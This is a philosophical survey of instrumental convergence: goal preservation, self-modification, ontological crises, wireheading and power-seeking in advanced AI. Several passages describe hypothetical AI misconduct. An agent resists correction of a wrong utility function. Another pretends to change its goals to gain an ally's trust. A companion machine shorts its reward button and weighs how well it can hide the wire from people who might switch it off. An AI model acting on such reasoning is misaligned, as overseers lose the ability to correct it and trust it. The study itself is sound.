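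Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to humans living with a superintelligent machine. He begins with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if computers got control, they might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Much work on AI safety tries to make such a machine friendly, but Sparrow replies that we would still be in the position of pets, even if the machine treated us kindly.

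Sparrow says that a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can challenge its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. A superintelligent machine could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so even a friendly one that consulted us and interfered only as we wished would do so only as long as it liked. A guarantee that it would never want to harm us would not be enough. It would have to be unable to harm us, and Sparrow doubts that we could impose such a limit. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) adds that the usual republican remedies, such as replacing officials or restricting their mandates, cannot remove domination that comes from the difference in ability itself.

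The argument is persuasive about a machine that happens to be kind, but less so about one that we could be certain would stay kind, and Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. Any large enough group of your neighbours could overpower you if they all decided to. If that possibility alone makes you unfree, hardly anyone has ever been free. If you are still free because your neighbours are so unlikely to try, then the likelihood of the machine turning on us should matter too.

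The same test applies to a machine that people own. Suppose an agent has a plan worth 10 to it, but there is a 20 per cent chance that its owner will stop the plan and leave the agent with nothing. The plan's expected utility is 8. A tamer plan that the owner would certainly allow is worth 9, so the agent chooses that one. The owner's power to interfere has changed what the agent does, even though the owner never used it. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes this point about a slave who adjusts his behaviour to suit his master and so never gives the master a reason to step in.

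Having no owner would be worth 1 to this agent. If the chance of the owner stopping the plan were 5 per cent, the bold plan would be worth 9.5 and independence only 0.5. If the chance were zero, independence would be worth nothing, even though the owner could still interfere and so would still dominate the agent by Pettit's definition. An agent that wants independence only as a means will therefore care about how likely its owner is to interfere, not about having an owner. Intelligence makes having an owner less of a disadvantage in one way, because an agent that can predict exactly what its owner will tolerate need not be cautious, and it also makes escape easier.

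The agent wouldn't have to be supreme to be independent in Pettit's sense. If people could use the off switch only under rules that required them to consider the agent's interests, and the agent could contest their decision, their power over it wouldn't be arbitrary. This would be hard to arrange between parties of very unequal ability. If the humans could enforce their decisions only because the agent let them, they would be the ones subject to arbitrary power. Sparrow concludes that there is a "profound tension between AI's freedom and our own."

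An agent with no possible master has this kind of freedom without doing anything to get it. Keeping it might take some effort, because a rival could appear, most likely one the agent made itself. Suppose it could send copies of itself, each as capable as the original, to run distant projects. If it wanted independence only as a means to its other goals, it would be happy to send copies that reliably shared those goals, but if it wanted independence for its own sake, it might refuse, because any copy would still be a possible master.

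Pettit associates freedom with how citizens relate to one another. By his "eyeball test", free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery because each knows that the others can't interfere with them at will. A solitary agent would have no master, but it couldn't have this relationship because it would have no fellow citizens.

### Why people value freedom beyond its use

People often want freedom that they will never use. A man who never travels may be furious if the government takes away his passport. A hypothesis from Klyubin and colleagues could explain part of this. Natural selection works mainly through death, so it is slow and gives an animal no feedback it can use while alive. They suggest that a creature would do better with an immediate sense of which situations are good, and that a preference for situations with more options would work in almost any environment.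 Their experiments evolve the sensors and movements of a simulated agent on a grid, so they don't test whether animals or people have such a preference.

If people do like having options in general, that liking is a shortcut. It helped our ancestors because they could not calculate which options would matter in ten years. A superintelligent agent could do far more of that calculation whenever it needed to, so it would have no use for the shortcut.

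The dislike of having a master may have a different source. Sparrow observes that anyone who has been at another person's mercy, as many women and many employees have, knows the effort of guessing what that person wants and trying not to annoy them. He adds that worrying about how one's superiors will respond makes it harder to plan. These are practical burdens, but people go on resenting a master who has stopped imposing them. That would make sense for a social animal whose powerful companions often changed their minds, though this is speculation. Resentment also discourages others from trying to take charge, and it is a better deterrent when it doesn't depend on calculation.

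Greater intelligence alone wouldn't give a machine either attachment, but its makers might. They could reward it for keeping its options open, as in simulated agents motivated by empowerment. They could also train it on so many different tasks that having options nearly always helped, and it might then come to want options for their own sake, as Mill's miser came to want money. Or it could inherit the attachment from people. For example, a superintelligent copy of someone who had spent years in prison would presumably hate locked doors at first, even if it could open any of them.

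## Why an agent would protect its final goals

Suppose engineers offered the copied prisoner an edit that would stop it from hating locked doors. If it only wanted to be rid of the distress, it would probably accept. But if it wanted freedom for its own sake, it would notice that after the edit it might let somebody lock it in and not mind, which is a reason to refuse. Bostrom uses the term goal-content integrity for an agent's instrumental reason to keep its present final goals from being changed. The argument for it has five premises:

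1. The agent has a final goal that depends on what happens in the future.
2. It can keep this goal or change it, and it can predict roughly what it would do in each case.
3. It judges both options by the final goal it has while it is choosing.
4. If it changed its goal, it would do less to achieve the present one.
5. The change wouldn't help the present goal in some other way that made up for this.

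If all five are true, the agent has an instrumental reason to keep its goal.

The key premise is that the agent judges a change to its goal by the goal it has now. Häggström also assumed this in his reply to Müller and Cannon. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a machine that makes paperclips and is considering whether to switch to thumbtacks. Since it hasn't switched yet, it compares the options by counting paperclips. A future with a billion thumbtacks and no paperclips scores zero, even though the machine would rate that future highly after switching.

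People who write about AI safety often illustrate this with a thought experiment about Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows that if he took it, he would kill people and be glad he had taken it. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die now, and his later satisfaction gives him no reason to take the pill.

The Gandhi example may be more persuasive than it should be, because Gandhi also believes killing is wrong, which gives him a moral reason to refuse the pill. A pure egoist has no such reason, but he would still turn down a pill that made him give his money away, unless he expected generosity to make him happier.

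Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same final goals could matter more than survival, since a copy with those goals could keep pursuing them. He suggests that among programs that can copy themselves, swap memories and download skills, it might make more sense to tell agents apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed Omohundro's version of this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, each action affects the world and also sets the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. To be cautious, they let the agent make any change to itself at any time.

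One of their examples is an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The agent discovers that, because of a bug, typing a certain command will replace its utility function with one that returns the maximum value, 1, whatever happens on the board.

Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future. Suppose it now wins half its games, but would win only one in ten if it stopped caring which moves it made. A win is worth 1 and any other result 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a utility of 1 in every future game adds up to 10.

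| How the agent values the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: by whatever utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant: by its present utility function, assuming it will play as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic: by its present utility function, predicting how it will play after the change | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, the ignorant agent has no preference, and the realistic agent leaves its goal alone.

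Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each kind of agent. A hedonistic agent can do no better than give itself a utility function that is always at its maximum. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it might do so by accident and start choosing bad actions. If a realistic agent starts with the best policy, any policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. It can still rewrite its code to run faster, since that doesn't make its actions any worse.

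Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because such an agent by definition maximises what its first utility function measures. The theorems therefore don't tell us which kind of agent a superintelligence would be. Greater intelligence should usually correct ignorance, since an agent that predicts well would notice that a new goal would change its behaviour, although designers could build one that left this prediction out of its calculations. Intelligence wouldn't correct hedonism, because the hedonistic agent has made no mistake about the facts. If it wanted company, it could change its goal so that being alone satisfied it completely. It might then worry mainly that someone would change it back. In the worst case, Everitt and colleagues say, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its rewards and might be hard to stop. In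 a milder case, it wouldn't care whether anyone shut it down.

If designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it would resist correction, because a corrected version would do less to achieve its current goal. Designers might try to avoid this by building an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want. But if that agent were also realistic, it would want to rewrite itself so that it stopped learning.

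A realistic chess agent might also leave its utility function alone but tamper with the chess program so that it reported wins that hadn't happened. This is a form of wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the evidence or reward it receives. Miller and colleagues discuss an agent that manipulates an internal meter of its own success, and say that we would have been wrong about its final goal, which must have been a high reading all along. This explanation is consistent with the claim that agents judge changes by their present goals. But like Häggström's answer about the paperclip maximiser that switched to preserving ecosystems, it can be made to fit almost anything an agent does.

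### The timing problem

Even a realistic agent might have no rational obligation to keep its goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality much as they define means-rationality. People who believe in instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality because they don't want to assume that a superintelligent agent has sensible ends. Southan and colleagues argue that means-rationality allows an agent to abandon its goal.

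In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. Nobody presents her with cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer has the goal, so she never fails to achieve a goal while she has it.

The claim is only that an agent that abandoned its goals wouldn't be instrumentally irrational. In an online discussion of the paper, Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and said the paper doesn't predict that machines will abandon their goals.

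A critic in the discussion replied with a simplified version of another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. The critic says that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she must keep her goal to get one.

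Southan and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself of the means to one's goal, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian threw away her paint, she would still want a blue wall and be unable to produce one, whereas if she lost the goal, she would no longer want a blue wall and so would not be disappointed. The critic answers that failing to take the necessary means to one's goal is irrational whether or not it leads to disappointment.

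The critic seems to have the stronger argument. Suppose that instead of losing her goal, Marian takes a poison that will kill her overnight. She won't have the goal on the second day either, so she will never fail to achieve a goal she has at the time. Yet if all she wants is to paint the wall, taking the poison is a very bad way to achieve that. Anyone who makes an exception for lost goals would have to explain why it doesn't also cover death.

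The exception is also hard to turn into a rule for making decisions. Suppose Ronya expects to be offered cake once, and counts it as a failure if she doesn't eat it. Judged by Monday's goal, keeping the goal leads to no failures and abandoning it leads to one. If she counts a failure only when she still has the goal, both options lead to none, which is the result Southan and colleagues need. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that she will be too ill to eat on Tuesday, keeping the goal leads to 0.1 expected failures and abandoning it still leads to none, so she should abandon it, along with every other goal she might fail to achieve. If she counts successes instead, keeping the goal leads to 0.9 expected successes and abandoning it leads to none, so she should keep it. She is indifferent only if she counts just the failures that happen while she has the goal, and is certain to succeed.

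Another participant in the discussion made a similar but more general point. An agent that adds up how well each future moment satisfies the goal it has at that moment wants to give itself very easy goals at once, like the hedonistic chess player, so it isn't indifferent to changing its goal. Southan denied that the argument was about such agents, because it claims only that giving up a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied, not that doing so satisfies anything.

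Other critics thought the argument worked only for extremely short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips today, but one of them also makes the agent want cakes instead of paperclips from tomorrow on. An agent that counts only today's paperclips has no reason to prefer either action. An agent that could make ten a day for ten days and cared about the total would get 100 by keeping its goal and 10 by changing it. Southan answered that the argument didn't depend on any particular utility function.

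Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. She wasn't writing about AI goals, but if Tenenbaum is right, Southan and colleagues need to show more than that Ronya is rational on Monday and again on Tuesday.

The dispute about rationality matters less for predicting what a machine would do. An agent that decides by the realistic calculation will keep its goal in the chess example, whether or not abandoning it would be irrational. One participant expected people to build agents roughly like this, because humans are like this and nobody has a good plan for making very useful machines that aren't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it assumes a superintelligent agent will resemble minds we know, whereas instrumental convergence was supposed to apply to completely alien ones. Gallow's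 result is more general because it covers random desires, but it shows only that Sia tends to preserve them.

### When changing a goal helps to achieve it

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may intentionally change its final goals. Two of them can arise when nobody else is around.

One reason an agent might change its final goals is that it has a final goal about its own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to be motivated by compassion. Similarly, a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes would happily take a pill that removed the craving.

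The other is the utility lost by storing a goal. Suppose storing part of an agent's utility function uses up 0.01 units of utility, and that part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of affecting a decision and improving the outcome by 5 units. Its expected benefit is only 0.005 units, so the agent should delete that part. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the agent has proved the conjecture, it can delete the part of its goal for the false case and lose nothing.

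Bostrom's remaining exceptions, social signalling and social preferences, involve other agents. In social signalling, an agent changes its goal because others can see the goal and use it to predict the agent's behaviour. An agent that really wants to keep its promises may get better offers than one that only says it will keep them. Omohundro described an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, even though taking revenge would leave it worse off, and shows the new goal to an enemy to deter an attack.

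An agent faces social preferences when others simply want it to have a certain goal, or not to have it. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that can read your utility function. He threatens to shoot you and then destroy everything you value unless you change your utility function. If you care about those things, the best way to protect them may be to stop caring about them.

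The villain is looking at the goal itself, so good behaviour won't satisfy him. This is also a reply to the objection that, if a different goal would lead to better behaviour by the agent's present standards, the agent could just behave that way and keep its goal.

Miller and colleagues conclude that an agent will usually want to rewrite its utility function only if it expects the change to give better results by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

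Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and expects to make 100 on its own. A thumbtack maker offers to pool resources, but only if the agent verifiably adopts a shared goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. The agent predicts that together they would make 150 paperclips and 150 thumbtacks. By its present goal, the agent should change its goal, because doing so would lead to 150 paperclips instead of 100.

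This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents. The agent still judges the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts its own later behaviour. But Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's next observations can't depend on how it has modified itself. Here they do, because the thumbtack maker looks inside the agent, and what it finds determines whether the thumbtack factories become available.

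The agent would do even better if it could pretend to change. Say that a successful pretence would let it use the pooled resources to make 250 paperclips, while getting caught would leave it with only 50. If d is the chance of getting caught, pretending is worth

250(1 − d) + 50d = 250 − 200d

This is more than 150 if d is below one half. The thumbtack maker can do the same calculation, so it will want evidence that is hard to fake. For this reason, Miller and colleagues expect many kinds of agents to make their utility functions easier to read.

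A good reputation might sometimes be enough for others to trust an agent, since an agent that breaks a promise may lose later deals. But Miller and colleagues argue that reputation is worth less to an agent that can rewrite itself. If it cheated someone, it could change its goal afterwards and regain the trust of others. Those who know that it could make itself honest will also wonder why it hasn't.

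Complete honesty isn't always the best choice either. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong will go away, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who isn't sure will only raid the fields. An agent that can't lie will say so whenever the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that it is weak. If the agent loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, it loses 50 on average if it can't lie, but only 10 if it is a known liar.

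### What a changed goal can lead to

Once the paperclip maker has adopted the shared goal, it will judge any further change by that goal. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the two allies then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave them with 80 paperclips and 80 thumbtacks, while surrender would produce 400 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The shared goal gives each product half the weight, so war is worth 80 and surrender is worth 200. The allies therefore adopt the third agent's goal, and the agent that originally wanted only paperclips now wants none to exist.

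A far-sighted agent would take this into account before joining the alliance. If the chance of such a meeting is r, the agent can expect 150(1 − r) paperclips from the alliance. It would still make 100 by staying alone, so it should join only if r is below one third. It could also protect itself by adding to its new goal a strong aversion to any later change that would be bad by the standard of its original goal. But the thumbtack maker might then trust it less, suspecting that the agent's fondness for thumbtacks was only provisional.

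Competition could push agents to change their goals much further. Miller and colleagues imagine many agents with the same technology competing for resources they need to survive. An agent that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. If everyone prefers allies who care most about their allies, an agent that gives 51 per cent of its utility function to loyalty will beat one that gives 50 per cent. A rival can then offer 52 per cent. Unless the agents agree on a limit and can detect cheating, the survivors will have given up nearly all of their original goals. They might end up with almost the same utility function, though Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. Goals might stay varied if different places reward different goals, or if a population is stable only with a mixture of aggressive and passive agents.

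They present these cases as exceptions to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, under which almost any final goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in any environment. An agent that understands bargaining better will see more reasons to rewrite itself, so among peers its goals would depend partly on its intelligence. They accept a weaker version, under which each combination is possible in some environment.

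An agent that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would probably not change its utility function, because it wouldn't need anyone's trust. If it were completely alone, only two of Bostrom's four reasons for changing final goals would remain, namely its preferences about its own goals and the resources needed to store them. Solitude therefore makes an agent less likely to change its final goals deliberately. If it wanted power or friends, for example, nobody would be there to pressure or persuade it to change that goal.

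An agent with no rivals might still expect to meet some later. Miller and colleagues suggest that a machine that came to dominate the solar system might consider what distant agents would infer about its goals from how it treated life on Earth. In a footnote, Bostrom discusses agents that treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might adopt a final goal of helping those others, because this would be evidence that they had decided to help it. However, it could get the same result by acting as if it had the goal.

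A final goal that an agent adopts to gain someone's trust doesn't lapse when the agent no longer needs that trust. Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story about a paperclip maximiser that its programmers can still switch off. To reassure them, it rewrites its utility function to give weight to their welfare, and later to everyone's. Eventually it becomes powerful enough to turn every human into paperclips, but by then it doesn't want to. It worries that its earlier self may have hidden code that would change it back, and uses a great deal of computing power to look for it.

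## How final goals could change anyway

Even if the former paperclip maximiser finds no hidden code that would change it back, its goals could still change in ways it didn't choose. It might discover that what it wanted doesn't exist, or build a cleverer successor that wants something else. Goal-content integrity gives an agent a reason to prevent such changes, but the agent may not be able to.

### When the world doesn't contain the goal

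Suppose engineers teach an agent classical physics and tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature. The agent works out the temperature from the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, and its new model of the world contains no clearly defined atoms, so it can't tell how well it is doing. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's utility function refers to things in its old ontology, or model of what exists, and may have no clear meaning in the new one. The agent can't plan until it has translated the function into the new ontology.

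De Blanc's method matches each state in the new model to the states in the old one that behave most like it. Two states behave alike if the agent's sensors give the same readings in both and the same actions lead to similar states. The new state's utility is the average utility of the old states it matches, weighted by the strength of each match.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five positions. His program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the middle position of the new corridor about equally between the two old middle positions. Only the right-hand end had any utility in the old corridor, so the same is true in the new one, and the agent goes there.

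A slightly different goal translates less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right-hand end, the same translation would give that position a utility of 1 and the new middle position a utility of about 0.5, even though the agent's old model had no middle position. De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc and impractical for large models. The program also reached different answers from different random starting points, and he reports the best of ten runs.

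An agent that wants a friend might at first think of people as lasting selves, and of a friend as a person who is fond of it. If it later came to model people as physical processes in which cells exchange signals, it might not find any part that is the self or the fondness. A translation like de Blanc's would then count processes as friends if they behaved as friends did in the old model, by seeking the agent's company, remembering its troubles and making sacrifices to help it. Most human friends would qualify, but so would a program that imitated a friend so well that nothing the agent did or sensed could reveal the difference.

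If the agent had wanted somebody who really felt something for it, this translation would have changed its goal. The agent might instead decide that fondness had always meant a certain feeling, and then be unable to tell which physical processes have feelings. Or it might conclude that only a lasting self could be a friend and that no such selves exist. Its goal would then have no object, like Ruth's wish to live near a correspondent who didn't exist. The agent couldn't work out which of these things it had wanted by learning more about brains.

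In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark gives the example of an AI programmed to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. It first encourages compassion and churchgoing, then learns enough about the brain to conclude that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks any goal we state in our present terms could become undefined in the same way. He says the only goals we can currently program that are sure to stay well-defined are those expressed in physical quantities, such as energy or "causal entropy", a rough measure of future opportunities.

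If Tegmark is right, some forms of the desire for power would survive discoveries about minds better than the desire for company would. An agent that wants a friend may have to redefine its goal each time its theory of minds changes, while one that wants as much energy as possible can keep its goal. Human ambition would survive less well than a desire for energy, because much of it is a wish to be obeyed or admired by other minds.

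A more intelligent agent faces ontological crises sooner because it replaces its theories faster, but its intelligence can also help it prepare for them. De Blanc suggests that programmers could translate a utility function into many possible ontologies before they switch the agent on, and an agent that expected to revise its theories could do the same. It should also face fewer crises once its theories are nearly correct. The most vulnerable agent may be one that is intelligent enough to replace its theory of what people are but hasn't yet thought about what it wanted from them.

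### Trusting a cleverer successor

An agent can't predict in detail what a more intelligent version of itself would do, because if it could, it would already be as intelligent as that version. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle. Similarly, a beginner watching a chess champion can't predict her moves, but he can predict that she will probably win, because he knows she is trying to. An agent that builds a successor needs to know what the successor will be trying to do.

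The agent might look for a proof that an action is safe for its goal. Suppose it acts only when it has such a proof, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will find proofs that the agent hasn't thought of. To approve of the successor in advance, the agent has to accept that everything provable by its own rules of reasoning is true.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. If a system of rules powerful enough for arithmetic could prove that all its own proofs were reliable, it could prove any statement, including false ones. The agent could still prove that a successor with weaker rules was reliable, but that successor could do the same only for one with weaker rules still. In a series of agents meant to improve, each would be able to prove less than the one before.

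In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) cite 2013 work on this obstacle by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. They credit Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They define one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other given the chance, and they look for conditions under which an agent would trust its later self.

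They assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. The villain with the scanner breaks this condition because he punishes an agent for its utility function. In a fair world, an agent that plans its response to every possible situation in a single calculation never does better by modifying itself, since it could have planned the behaviour that the modification would produce. But Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because the agent makes only one decision and so isn't really trusting anyone, and because no real agent could plan its whole life in one calculation.

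An agent that makes one decision at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is its second choice. It gets $10 if it chose green both times, $5 if red both times, and otherwise nothing. If p is its probability that it chose red the first time, red is worth 5p and green is worth 10(1 − p), so it should choose red if p is above two thirds. An agent that expects to think this way could gain by first changing itself into one that always chooses green.

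Demski and colleagues can prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself if they assume it never faces such problems. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and present their attempts to replace it as mathematical sketches.

An agent can also have good reason to accept an upgrade that might change its goal. Suppose an upgrade would make a paperclip maximiser ten times as productive, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the upgraded agent would want something else and make no paperclips. The upgrade multiplies the expected number of paperclips by 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the agent should accept it. If it accepts fourteen such upgrades, the chance that its goal survives them all is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 per cent. It has probably lost its goal, even though each decision was right by the standard of that goal.

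Greater intelligence doesn't clearly raise or lower this risk. A more intelligent agent is better at checking a successor, but the successor it wants to build is also more intelligent and so harder to check. The risk depends more on how large each improvement is and how urgently the agent needs it. A singleton could make small improvements and test each one for a century, whereas an agent with rivals might have to take bigger risks.

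### Small mistakes in self-modification

Everitt and colleagues proved that realistic agents don't change for the worse, but they assumed that such an agent always chooses the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies an agent that is only nearly perfect. The agent begins as an "ε-optimiser", which means that the expected discounted utility of its policy is at most ε below that of the best policy.

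The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. If its discount factor is γ, the most it can collect in total is 1/(1 − γ). Tětek and colleagues prove that if the agent can also rewrite itself at each step, its expected loss from step t onwards can grow as large as about

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

Suppose an agent looks after a museum and counts each good year as 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the years to come are worth at most 10. Let ε be 0.01, a thousandth of that total. If the agent changes its code in a way that will make it neglect the museum permanently from year 67, it will then lose everything it could still have achieved. But measured from year 1, the loss is only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, slightly less than 0.01, so an ε-optimiser could make this mistake.

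The table compares this agent's worst case with that of a perfect optimiser whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step.

| Year | Limit on the loss for the nearly perfect optimiser | Limit on the loss for the perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.2 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.2 |

The perfect optimiser starts out worse but doesn't deteriorate, because it never adopts a change that looks bad by its own standards. Even if its probabilities are off by up to one percentage point, it can lose at most about 1.65, and this limit doesn't grow.

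Greater intelligence should make ε smaller, but this mainly postpones the problem. In the museum example, making ε ten times smaller gives the agent only about 22 more years. Caring more about the future delays the problem longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error that is again a thousandth of the total might not ruin everything until year 689.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. An agent that was still an ε-optimiser in year 67 would lose at most 0.01 from then on, but being careful in year 1 doesn't guarantee that it will be careful later. They also ask whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. It might be, though in their model its reasoning about this would be subject to the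 same errors.

Strictly speaking, the agent's policy changes in the model, and the original utility function is only the standard for judging that change. But by Armstrong's test, an agent's goals depend on the outcomes it reaches from different starting points, so an agent that neglects the museum whatever happens no longer has the museum as a goal.

### Taking the reward instead

Designers could avoid ontological crises by defining an agent's goal in terms of its sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same when the agent changes its theory of what causes them. De Blanc mentions AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, which always tries to maximise the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc considers this approach unsatisfactory because designers care about what an agent does to the world, and the reward is only a stand-in that the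 agent may try to manipulate.

Engineers might train a machine to keep an old man company by giving it a reward each time he presses a button to show that he enjoyed talking to it. If the machine comes to want the reward itself, it could get more by running a wire across the button's contacts and ignoring the man. It would then have no use for company, but it would still have a use for power, because it would need electricity and a way to stop anyone from removing the wire.

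It might wait before doing this. Suppose conversation earns it 0.8 a day and the wire would earn it 1. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, conversation is worth 80 in total, and the wire is worth 100 if nobody interferes. If there is a chance q each day that someone will notice the wire and switch the machine off, the wire is worth

1/(1 − 0.99(1 − q))

This is more than 80 only if q is below about 0.25 per cent. A machine that couldn't hide the wire that well would keep talking to the old man, perhaps for years. A more intelligent machine would be better at hiding the wire and so more likely to use it.

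It is less clear what a machine would do if it wanted the man's company rather than the reward, but Tegmark's comparison with human evolution suggests that it might use the wire too. Natural selection optimised us to pass on our genes by giving us rough preferences, such as a desire for sex and a taste for sweet things. We now satisfy these with protected sex and diet drinks, which do nothing for our genes. Tegmark thinks a machine that understood itself well enough might find the goal we gave it as banal as we find passing on our genes, and look for loopholes.

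The comparison gives good reason to doubt that makers will get the goals they intended, but not to expect a machine to discard its own final goals. Most people who use contraceptives aren't giving up the goal of passing on their genes, because they never had it. As Tegmark himself says, we are loyal to our preferences and not to the genetic goal behind them. By analogy, a machine would keep whatever goals it had actually acquired in training, even if its makers had intended something else.

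A machine that wanted the man's company would refuse the wire because it could foresee that their conversations would end, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

However, people who don't want heroin can come to want it by trying it. Similarly, if the machine is still learning from its rewards and touches the wire once by accident, training will strengthen whatever made it do that. After a few repetitions, it may want the wire more than the conversation. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to avoid the wire or ask its makers to remove it. Intelligence therefore helps an agent pursue the goal it already has, whether that means protecting a goal about the world or seizing reward.

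### Means that become ends

A motive that began as a means to something else can continue without it. The psychologist Gordon Allport called such motives functionally autonomous in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). A miser's love of money is one example. Another is a retired night nurse who still gets up at three in the morning to check that everyone in the house is breathing. She once did this to keep patients alive and to keep her job. Now nobody is ill and nobody pays her, but she can't sleep until she has checked.

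In 2022, researchers reported something similar in a simple game where an agent had to open chests with keys. It got points for opening chests but none for collecting keys. According to Thorstad, it still developed a goal of collecting keys, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then kept chopping as fast as it could in new environments and destroyed the forest.

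As in CoinRun, the wrong goal can fit the training as well as the right one. If keys are scarcer than chests, every key is worth picking up, so an agent that wants keys for their own sake can earn as many points as one that wants them only to open chests. Unlike the nurse, the agent may have valued keys for their own sake from early in its training, without ever treating them purely as a means.

Alex Turner, the first author of "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power", thinks AI systems might come to want power in a similar way. Writing online as TurnTrout, he says he expects people to set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably on their own. Many tasks involve gaining some power. For example, an assistant that organises a conference may need a budget and access to other people's calendars. When it succeeds, training reinforces the behaviour that got it these things. Turner concludes there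 is a "decent chance" that the reinforced parts of the system will seek power for the system's own sake as well as for the user's benefit.

The last step is the least certain. The assistant's success would also reinforce a tendency to get calendar access when a user needs it and give it up afterwards. Turner's argument doesn't show which tendency would be stronger.

A commenter called gwern couldn't see how this differed from ordinary instrumental power-seeking. A useful agent keeps some savings or buys a little extra computing power in case something goes wrong, even if it can't say what. People buy insurance for the same reason. An agent also has to stop deliberating at some point and act. Gwern compared this to muscles, which "intrinsically desire" to contract when they get the signal, although the movement is still a means to something the person wants.

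The difference would show only if the savings became useless and the agent still kept them. Turner's two predictions don't test for this. He expects AI systems to be easy to steer towards power, and to seek it in unfamiliar situations without any larger plan. Gwern thinks both predictions are already true, and would be true of any flexible agent with useful habits.

Thorstad expects mistaken goals to become rarer as systems grow more capable and encounter more varied environments. Varied training would probably help with keys, since any level with too many keys would expose the problem. It would help less with power. Power is useful in nearly every environment, so an agent that wanted it as an end would rarely do worse in training than one that wanted it as a means.

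Wanting power as an end could even be slightly more efficient than working out each time whether power is worth having. Suppose power is useless in 2 per cent of training tasks, and seeking it in those tasks reduces the reward by 1 per cent. An agent that always seeks power then loses only 0.02 per cent of its reward on average. If working out whether to seek power would reduce its reward by 0.1 per cent, the agent does better by wanting power as an end.

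As with a general liking for options, a more intelligent agent would have less need for this shortcut. But if it already wanted power as a final goal, greater intelligence would make it better at protecting that goal. So it matters whether the agent acquires the goal before or after it becomes intelligent enough not to need the shortcut.

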